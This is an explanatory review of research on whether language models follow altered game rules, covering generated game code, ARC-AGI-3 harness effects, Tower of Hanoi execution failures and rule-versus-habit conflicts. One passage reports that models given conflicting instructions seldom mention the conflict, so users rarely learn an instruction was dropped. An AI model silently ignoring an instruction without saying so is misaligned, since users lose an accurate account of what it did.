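*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists five functions that a game program needs. They return the legal moves, the state after a move, whose turn it is, the final scores, and what each player can see. These functions express much the same information as the keywords of the Game Description Language, but a model can write them in Python, which is far more common in its training data.

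In a chess program, the knight's rule can be a pair of numbers. This function finds the squares that a knight can reach on an empty board:

```
leap = (1, 3)    # (1, 2) in ordinary chess

def knight_targets(file, rank):
    a, b = leap
    return [(file + i*x, rank + j*y)
            for x, y in [(a, b), (b, a)]
            for i in (1, -1) for j in (1, -1)
            if 1 <= file + i*x <= 8 and 1 <= rank + j*y <= 8]
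```

If the files are numbered, b1 is (2, 1). The function tries all eight leaps from there and keeps the three that stay on the board: c4 (3, 4), a4 (1, 4) and e2 (5, 2). A second function removes e2 because White's own pawn is there. A third makes each remaining move on a copy of the board and rejects it if an enemy piece could then capture the king.

The third function can also call `knight_targets`, and then the less obvious consequences of the change need no extra work. For a knight on b7, the function's results include e8, so the program detects the check that a model might overlook. It also finds that a black knight on e4 prevents White from castling. But if the programmer repeated the ordinary knight's leaps in the test for check, changing only the first copy would leave the program with two contradictory rules for how a knight moves. A person or a model editing an existing chess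 program has to look for such copies.

The researchers usually add Monte Carlo tree search to choose moves. It simulates many games from the current position, using the program's legal moves. It favours moves that have done well so far but sometimes tries the others. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the result, for example by making random moves until the game ends, and updates the average results of the moves that led there. It needs no training on the new game, so it can start as soon as the program is ready.

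### Twelve games under false names

Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Boardwalk*, tested the translation step by itself by asking three models to program twelve board games from English rules. Six were well known, including chess and checkers, and six were obscure, such as Kharebga and Unashogi. To make the models less likely to reproduce memorized code, the researchers gave the games and pieces false names. Tic-tac-toe became "Peridot", with A and V in place of X and O.

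Each model wrote three versions of every game: one with no required form, one that fitted a standard interface the researchers supplied, and one that adapted the first version to that interface. The researchers then played the 108 programs by hand.

| Model | Correct, free form | Correct, standard interface | Correct, adapted | Correct, total | Unplayable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 20 of 36 | 0 |
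| GPT-4o | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 36 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 36 | 12 |

Some of the failures come from the interface. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got three-quarters of the games right when it could organise the code as it liked. Some programs crashed only because they used a function's old name, and a common fault was leaving out the function that decides whose turn is next.

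Other errors were about the games themselves. In checkers, most programs let a player ignore a capture, although the rules in the prompt made capturing compulsory. In Kharebga, they removed several trapped pieces at once when they shouldn't have, and in Unashogi they let one piece move diagonally backwards. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also wrote games that ended after the first move. In these games, players start by placing their pieces and later win by capturing the opponent's. The program ended the game because the second player had no pieces yet.

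The checkers error could be a case of prior conflict, since many people play casually without compulsory captures and simple programs often leave the rule out. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may have been unclear, but each of these three rules appeared correctly in at least one program. No model programmed Nine Men's Morris correctly. The game's pieces stand on points joined by lines, and the models had trouble recognising which points were neighbours when the board was laid out as a rectangular grid.

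These results are weak by current standards, but the models had only one attempt, saw no example code, and couldn't run what they had written. A programmer working under those conditions would make mistakes too.

### Letting the model test its code

Google DeepMind's system lets the model find its mistakes. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games between players who moved at random. The model wrote a Python program, and the system used every recorded move to test whether the program allowed the move and produced the right position and score. When a test failed, the model received the error message and revised its code, until every test passed or it had made 500 attempts.

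Four of the ten games were new. One was a chess variant on a 5 × 5 board, with a general, infantry and cavalry as pieces. A player wins by capturing the enemy general, so the program needs no test for check. The model needed about five calls on average to write a program for this game, and the program then passed every test on 10,000 fresh transitions from one position to the next. When given raw descriptions in the Game Description Language, the same model had listed the legal moves of ordinary chess correctly in only 15% of cases. Ordinary chess is a harder game, but the gap is still large.

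Lehrach and colleagues then had the program, combined with tree search, play against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Gemini had the same rules and the same five records but no list of legal moves, and it forfeited if it made an invalid move. The table covers the five games without hidden information, with 200 matches per game.

| Game | Program won | Program lost | Drawn | Wins by forfeit |
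|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Four in a row on a 6 × 6 grid (new) | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess variant on a 5 × 5 board (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |

The last row is some of the most direct evidence on whether a model can play altered chess from its rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep making valid moves until the end in 189 of 200 games, even though it could write a faultless program for the same game. It seems to have known the rules but not followed them reliably.

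The comparison isn't quite even, however. The written rules give each piece's moves as pairs of numbers, such as (1, 2) for the cavalry, but don't specify which direction is positive or whether it reverses for the second player. Both versions of the model had to work this out from the sample games. The version that wrote code could correct a wrong interpretation after a failed test, whereas the direct player lost the game at its first invalid move. The move format may also have caused some forfeits. Backgammon's move notation is elaborate, which could help explain why the direct player forfeited every backgammon game.

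The forfeits also mean that the chess result shows little about strategy. The two grid games are more informative, since the program won nearly all of them through play rather than by forfeit. To check how much relying on the generated code weakened play, Lehrach and colleagues also matched the program against the same search procedure using a human-written version of each game. In the chess variant, the program won 67 games, lost 60 and drew 73, so it played about as well as it would have with perfect rules.

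The program beat or matched the direct player in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War, a new card game. It beat the direct player at gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages, even though the model's code still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong after 500 attempts. The program forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against an opponent with the correct code, but the direct player forfeited at least 99% of its games against the program.

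### Games from Wikipedia

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a much larger scale. To compare search procedures on unfamiliar games, they had language models turn Wikipedia's descriptions of 360 games into C++ programs. Of these games, 159 are card games and 166 have hidden information. One is Achi, a game from Ghana in which players each place four pieces on a nine-point board and then slide them along lines to make three in a row.

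The model received error messages from the compiler, the software that turns C++ code into a runnable program, and had up to 100 attempts to fix them. A program can compile and still get the rules wrong, so Li and colleagues tested the method on 38 games for which they already had trusted, human-written code. They ran 10,000 games with random moves and with tree search, and checked whether the model's program and the human-written code listed the same legal moves in every position. They also checked that the games ended properly and that the scoring was fair to both sides. All 38 programs passed.

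This is a big improvement on the programs in *Boardwalk*, although repeated attempts account for some of it. The 38 games also include chess, Othello and backgammon, and the models have probably seen many programs for those. Nobody had trusted code for the 360 games, so the correctness of their programs is inferred from the other 38. Li and colleagues also selected articles with complete and unambiguous rules, which many real leaflets lack.

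Correct rules don't make a program strong, either. Li and colleagues tested their best search procedure against specialised programs set to their easiest levels. It scored at most 7% in chess, at most 10% in Go and 32–41% in Othello. The search had the correct rules for all three games but was much worse than its opponents at evaluating positions.

### Rules that the tests miss

A program can pass all its tests and still lack a rule that hardly ever matters in random games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with DeepMind's 5 × 5 chess variant plus a tiebreak that awards some games to the player with more material. The tiebreak decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones.

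A program without the tiebreak passed every test on a sample that happened not to include it. It was also right about more than 98% of the positions that came up in its own search. Yet it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% for a program that had them all. The expected damage from such an omission follows a simple formula:

expected loss = cost of the missing rule × (1 − *r*)ᴺ

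Here *r* is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and *N* is the number of sample games. If *r* is 2.5%, five sample games would miss the tiebreak 88% of the time (0.975⁵), and a hundred would still miss it 8% of the time. Castling past a square that a knight attacks would be a similar case in altered chess, because random players seldom get the chance to castle.

More examples didn't solve the problem. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series correctly encoded the rules they were given, but they didn't work out the missing one in any of Aguilar Martín's set-ups, even from examples chosen to show it. He describes their work as translating rules rather than inferring them. The Gemini models that silently completed the rules of the trading game farmers could use common sense to fill the gaps, but nothing suggests an arbitrary tiebreak. A complete set of rules is therefore more useful to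 a model that writes code than many sample games. Testing the program on games between good players also helps, since a rare rule is more likely to matter in those games.

### When nobody has written the rules

Newer models have become much better at working out rules for themselves. The clearest evidence is their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player sees a grid, tries actions, and has to discover how the game works and what the goal is. Leading models scored below 1% when the test launched. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

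The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. On its low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other.

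OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the higher figure, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with changed settings, but it doesn't mention the other two models. If those models used the standard harness, 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs, and it would still be a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with the number people took. It had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. On its highest reasoning setting, in the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer on average. The median leaves out people who gave up on a level, so the comparison is with the more successful players. Counting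 actions measures how much experience a player needs but not how much thought, and Astra could reason at length between actions while the people had no scratch pad.

Astra's notes fall between reasoning about rules and writing them as a program. Astra recorded how objects behaved, where they were and what to do next in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Another note, "9−=(39,4)", gives the point on the grid to click to shorten mechanism 9. Other models have done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise.

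No computer runs this shorthand, so the model has to read the notes and apply them itself, and it can still make mistakes. The shorthand alone cannot explain the 99.9% score, because the harness that relied on visible notes produced the lower score. It may be more a sign of how well the model understood the games than the cause of its success.

In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. For a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This program did the same job as DeepMind's tests, but Astra wrote it without being told to and without a rulebook.

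### Retraining for each variant

AlphaZero takes the opposite approach to changed rules. It also combines a program for the rules with tree search, but people supply the program, and a neural network learns from practice which positions and moves are promising. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the only knowledge of the games it received was their rules.

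In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess. Castling is illegal in one, while in others pawns can move sideways or players can capture their own pieces. Each change is about as small as the altered knight, yet the researchers trained a new network from scratch for every variant, for a million steps each.

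AlphaZero needed this training to play well. Its moves would have been legal without it, because its search considers only the moves that the rules program allows. For example, a certain knight move by Black is unsafe in ordinary chess because White can then attack two knights at once by advancing a pawn two squares. The move is safe in the variant where pawns can move only one square at a time, but a network trained on ordinary chess would tend to avoid it. Networks transfer even less well between different games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

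A language model that writes the rules program avoids the wait but plays worse. Lehrach and colleagues combined the two methods by training a small network for ten million steps inside the program that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the 5 × 5 chess variant. The network beat the direct player in about 95% of games, again partly through forfeits, but lost almost every game to tree search using the same program. The network is faster than tree search, however, because it can choose a move without searching.

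### Is the model still following the rules?

A model that writes a correct program for altered chess has understood the altered rule in a demanding sense, because the program has to give the right answer in every position, including ones the model never considered. A model that could only repeat the words "three squares and one" couldn't write one. The code is also easier to check than a model's reasoning, because anyone can run it on a difficult position and see which moves it allows.

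The moves are weaker evidence about the model, because the computer applies the rule and the search chooses the move. The method therefore suits anyone who wants reliable play, but it is unsuitable for testing whether the model would follow the rule unaided. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 5 × 5 board show how much a model's play with a program can differ from its play without one. ARC Prize similarly treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which ARC Prize's human players didn't have.

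One could object that this is too strict, since the model wrote the program itself, and people also use aids such as a leaflet or a friend who knows the game. The objection has some merit when a model decides for itself to write and test a program, as Astra did, because choosing a reliable method is part of being good at a task. It has less merit when researchers build the tests, the search and the loop that sends back errors, as in DeepMind's system.

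Someone who programmed a computer to play altered chess would deserve credit for understanding the knight's new rules, but we would still want to watch them at a board before deciding whether they could play the game themselves.

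## What do the results show about generalising from instructions?

When a model states a rule correctly and then breaks it, researchers can disagree about why. The model may have repeated the rule without a working understanding of the game. It may have understood the rule but made a mistake during a long task. Or the rule may have influenced the model, but less than an old habit did. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors.

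### Is there a model of the game?

Marcus compares language models with ordinary chess programs, which store the current position, update it after every move and use it to find the legal moves. Alan Turing designed such a program in the 1940s, and Stockfish still works this way. A programmer can't point to any such record in a language model. According to Marcus, the model gets through the opening by continuing familiar sequences of moves, and it makes illegal moves later because no memorised sequence fits the position any more. He concludes that it never forms a world model, by which he means a lasting internal record of things and their properties that the system keeps up to date.

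Marcus's main example is that ChatGPT correctly told him, with a full explanation, that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made that move in a game a reader sent him. OpenAI's o3 captured a knight with a pinned pawn. When Marcus played tic-tac-toe against xAI's Grok 3 with y's and z's instead of X's and O's, he won in four moves, but Grok kept playing.

The argument's conclusion does not follow, because a network with no visible record of the board might still store one in a form that nobody has learned to read. Marcus himself mentions research from 2023 on a network that seemed to keep track of the board in Othello, though he knows of no other solid case. He notes that some researchers use "world model" more broadly, for anything that predicts the next state from the current state and a move. He doubts that this is enough for general intelligence, but it is most of what a player needs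 to apply the rules. By that definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a fairly good model of chess, since it could usually predict the next position exactly.

Marcus's claim about memorised sequences holds up well for models that answer without much reasoning. GPT-5 on its minimal setting, for example, made far more illegal moves in strange positions than in familiar openings. But with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves even in positions from random play that appeared in no database, so it can't have been continuing a game it remembered. Marcus wrote in June 2025 and quoted the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who had forced o3 into illegal moves within a few turns and saw "no apparent progress" in reasoning models' chess. The leading models of autumn 2026 on ChessBenchLLM's leaderboard nearly always move legally at the first attempt.

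The contradiction about the queen is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with goal neglect can also describe a rule that they aren't following. The atomic chess results are a more direct problem for Marcus, because models correctly predicted that a move would let the opponent blow up their king, and then played it.

*chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) argues that because chess has fixed rules and an enormous number of published games, models that don't form a lasting world model there are unlikely to form one anywhere. This would be convincing if current models still lost track of ordinary games as badly as older ones did. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding* reported in 2024 that even the best models could perform well without a coherent model of the world's rules and then fail unexpectedly on similar tasks,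 which is still a good reason not to infer understanding from a high score.

Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* questions whether people have world models of the kind Marcus requires. On this view, people have messy habits of thought that look like a formal model when they work well. If so, a few absurd mistakes show that a language model's representation of a game is patchy, but not that it lacks one. Marcus is still right about reliability, because even the newest language models sometimes try an illegal move in ordinary chess, whereas Stockfish never does.

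### Slips in carrying out a rule

The execution view is that models often know what to do but make mistakes while doing it. Much of the debate concerns an experiment at Apple in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle with complete rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed without changing the rules.

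Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small versions of the puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of room for more. Models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a solution algorithm and they only had to carry out the steps. The same happened in Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces swap sides along a line.

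In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus treated the result as support for his position and quoted Mirzadeh's judgment that the models' process is "not logical and intelligent". But the result also fits the execution view. If a model already knows the algorithm, a second copy in the prompt will not help it, and its mistakes must have some other cause than not knowing the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues reply that Checker Jumping is probably less familiar than the Tower of Hanoi, so models should have gained from the algorithm there. This is reasonable, although nobody outside the companies knows how familiar the models were with either puzzle.

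Lawsen (2025) responded with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. He objected that the experiment confused reasoning with writing out every move. Some models stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continues. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models succeeded with 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without certain people being left together. Lawsen also pointed out that some of these puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

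The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They note that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker because, by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The models also made wrong moves rather than just stopping early. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

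*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi when there were about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. Yet Gemini solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves solve the puzzle. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

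### How small errors grow

A simpler task separates execution from planning more cleanly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer directly, even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

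The same arithmetic as for a run of legal moves gives the length *H* of the longest task that a model can finish with probability *s*, if each step succeeds independently with probability *p*:

*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

With *s* at one half, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693, so a small gain in accuracy can look like a sudden new ability.

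In practice, accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that some of the model's earlier totals were wrong. Models, including larger ones, made more new errors when the conversation contained more earlier ones. A harness that leaves rejected moves in the conversation might similarly lead to more errors in a game. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

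Reasoning also let models handle far more steps in one go. The table gives the longest list of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate per step this would imply if errors were independent.

| Model (2025, reasoning) | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
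| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Adding numbers is easier than playing chess, because the order of the steps doesn't matter and no step needs judgment. But GPT-5's result makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't carry out a long procedure.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further by changing the set-up. They solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves with fairly small models that did no long reasoning. Each request to a model covered a single move from the current position. The system repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with only one wrong answer, it wins with probability

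*pᵏ* ÷ (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

If a model is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives it about a one-in-three chance of making a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this condition fails in Checker Jumping. They gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle by voting on isolated moves. It succeeded in 76% of runs when it also looked eight moves ahead on the moves where its answers disagreed.

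An error that a model repeats in the same position is closer to a local misunderstanding than to a random slip, and different models had trouble with different positions. Similarly, in chess, most illegal moves with scattered pieces came when the king was in check. The execution view therefore needs qualifying, because some errors come from the length of a task, while others come from particular situations in which a model applies the rule wrongly every time.

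*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on written arithmetic procedures. Across 15 models, the share of correct answers fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could need a result from up to seven steps back. Some of these procedures involve very hard arithmetic, because 95 multiplications can produce a number with more than 150 digits. A fairer measure checks each step against the model's own previous values and allows a small margin of error. By that measure, the share of steps that models carried out correctly before their first error fell from 89% to 28%. The 15 models include small ones and large open ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but not the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

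### A rule that competes with habit

Models do very badly when a rule contradicts what they have learned, and neither a missing world model nor a slip explains why. On the graded view, models use rules to varying degrees. The prompt and the training both make certain moves more likely, and the model's choice depends on which has more influence in that position.

There is some evidence of such competition inside networks. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models worked examples of an arithmetic rule, one of which was corrupted. In their last layers, the models showed strong confidence in both the right rule and the wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe networks that learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept making mistakes because memorised answers interfered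 until further training removed them. In both cases, a network could have the right rule and still give the wrong answer. Neither experiment set a written rule against a habit from a familiar game, so they show only that the mechanism is possible.

Reasoning usually makes models more likely to follow a stated rule. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested prompts that contained conflicting instructions and a rule stating which had priority. Among replies that clearly followed one instruction, a large Qwen3.5 model obeyed the priority rule 76% of the time without thinking and 95% with it. But no model, with or without thinking, reliably followed even a two-level priority rule in 95% of its usable replies. Models also mentioned the conflict in fewer than 3% of cases, so a user would rarely learn that the model hadn't followed one of the instructions.

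There is less evidence that stronger models follow stated rules better. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were less likely than smaller ones to go along with a text that contradicted what they had learned. That can be a good thing, since models should often reject false statements, which are different from the rules of a game. *Absurd World* (2026) cites earlier work that is closer to games, in which larger models relied on memorised shortcuts when a rule conflicted with their expectations. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites Camassa and Shiller's finding that repeated examples that break an instruction can make a model less likely to follow it, and that scores on standard tests are a poor guide to which models this affects.

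More forceful wording doesn't reliably help. *Task Matters* (2025) compared weak, neutral and strong instructions about which information to use. Mistral-7B's results changed little, and OLMo-7B did much worse when told it "MUST" follow a restriction.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) offers a useful way to detect habit. It gives small models an instruction that conflicts with the usual task and scores their answers against the usual solution. A model that gets the "right" answer has then ignored the instruction. The altered knight allows the same check, because an illegal 1.Nc3 is exactly what habit would produce. The explanations differ in other ways too:

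| | No model of the game | Slips in execution | Competition with habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors occur | In any unfamiliar position | Late in long games or long reasoning | Where habit and rule disagree, even on move one |
| Typical wrong knight move | No clear pattern | A move from the wrong square | The ordinary knight's move |
| Predicting the result of a given move | Poor | Good for a single move | Good, unless habit suggests another result |
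| Effect of single-step requests and voting | Small | Large | Small where habit is stronger than the rule |

Several results fit the last column. In atomic chess, the extra losses appeared in positions the researchers selected because ordinary habits mislead there, but not in unselected positions. In the renaming experiment, game descriptions full of everyday words caused more errors than descriptions full of random strings. In Baba Is You, rules that contradict common sense lowered Gemini 3 Pro Preview's performance far more than people's.

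Habit can't explain all the errors, though. GPT-5 also made illegal moves with scattered pieces under the ordinary rules of chess, where the habitual way of moving each piece is also the correct one. The three explanations are compatible, and one game could contain all three kinds of error. The graded view also risks explaining too much, since any mixture of right and wrong moves could count as partial rule use. It makes a prediction only if someone says in advance which positions will cause errors.

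### What makes a comparison with people fair?

Tests for language models often come without a human result for comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed papers that introduce such tests and found a human result in 146 and none in 305. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which documents many odd errors by language models, warns that errors alone don't show that models differ from people, because that would require testing people on the same examples.

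Giving people and language models the same test can mislead if the conditions differ. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about nested sentences, such as "the keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hardest cases better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When he added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

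Millière and Rathkopf distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does in a particular test. A person who knows the answer may still fail because of nerves, and a model may fail because the test also requires some unrelated skill or because it has to answer without room to reason. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom doubt its failures.

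Another of their cases closely resembles a changed game. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?", but worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which models do badly without running code. The altered knight may cause a similar difficulty, because a model that reads the position as a line of text has to count the three squares that a person can see on a board.

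The principle of removing unrelated demands helps to decide which aids models can fairly receive in games. Showing a model the board is fair because people can see it too and don't have to remember the position. Retries are fair if both sides get them. A list of legal moves is a problem because working those out is what a test of rule-following should measure. A harness that preserves a model's notes or hidden reasoning may only give it what a person would remember anyway, but on ARC-AGI-3 the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score so much that any comparison with people has to include which harness was used.

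People have advantages of their own, since an adult who opens a new game has usually played dozens of others and already knows that players take turns and that two pieces seldom share a square. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to state which group of people they mean. The usual claim about people concerns someone who has just read the rules, whereas Marcus correctly remarks that no experienced chess player would try to jump a queen over a knight. Models have different advantages: they have read far more about games than any person, and some write thousands of words before a move.

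Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but he argues that they fail for lack of memory, while a machine has gigabytes of it. This treats stored data as if it were working memory. The running-total experiment shows that a model can have the whole history in its prompt and still lose count. Marcus also argues that machines are meant to be reliable where people aren't. That is sensible for anyone choosing a tool, but it changes the question from whether models understand rules as people do to whether they are as dependable as ordinary software.

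Models may also succeed by methods unlike people's. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this is no evidence against competence if the method is general. An unusual algorithm that works for all numbers counts as competence at addition, but a table of memorised sums doesn't, because it fails on any sum that is missing. By the same standard, a model's competence at changed games should be judged by how many different changes it can handle.

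### When the test resembles the training

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to material like their training data and badly beyond it. Companies train new models partly on what older ones got wrong, so if he is right, a newer model may pass an old test only because its training data now covers that test.

Gelman uses the phrase "retroactively validated hype" for the resulting pattern, in which a company claims that its system can do something, critics show that it can't, and a year later it can. He thinks developers usually respond with general improvements, not just a correction for the published example. Readers of *Retroactively Validated Hype* disagreed. One regarded such corrections as patches. Another pointed out that nobody can edit one answer into a network with billions of weights, and a third that training on a few examples always changes behaviour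 elsewhere in ways developers can't predict. A single repaired example proves little, because the success could come from a memorised answer, practice on similar puzzles or a broader ability.

Familiarity from training data is also easy to invoke after the fact, so it is a convincing explanation only when it predicts which new cases will fail. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models failed at river crossings because large examples are rare online. But Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs, and puzzles that large are presumably rarer still, which counts against rarity as a general explanation.

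Whether success counts as generalisation depends on the claim. Suppose a company trained a model on thousands of chess variants with altered pieces, and the model then played correctly with a leap it had never seen. It would have generalised from one altered piece to another, and we could fairly say that it can follow new rules for chess pieces, though it might still fail at a new card game. People also rely on practice, and nobody dismisses a player's quick grasp of a new board game because she has learned fifty others. But those fifty games were not chosen to resemble the new one, whereas a company can choose its training data with a particular test in mind.
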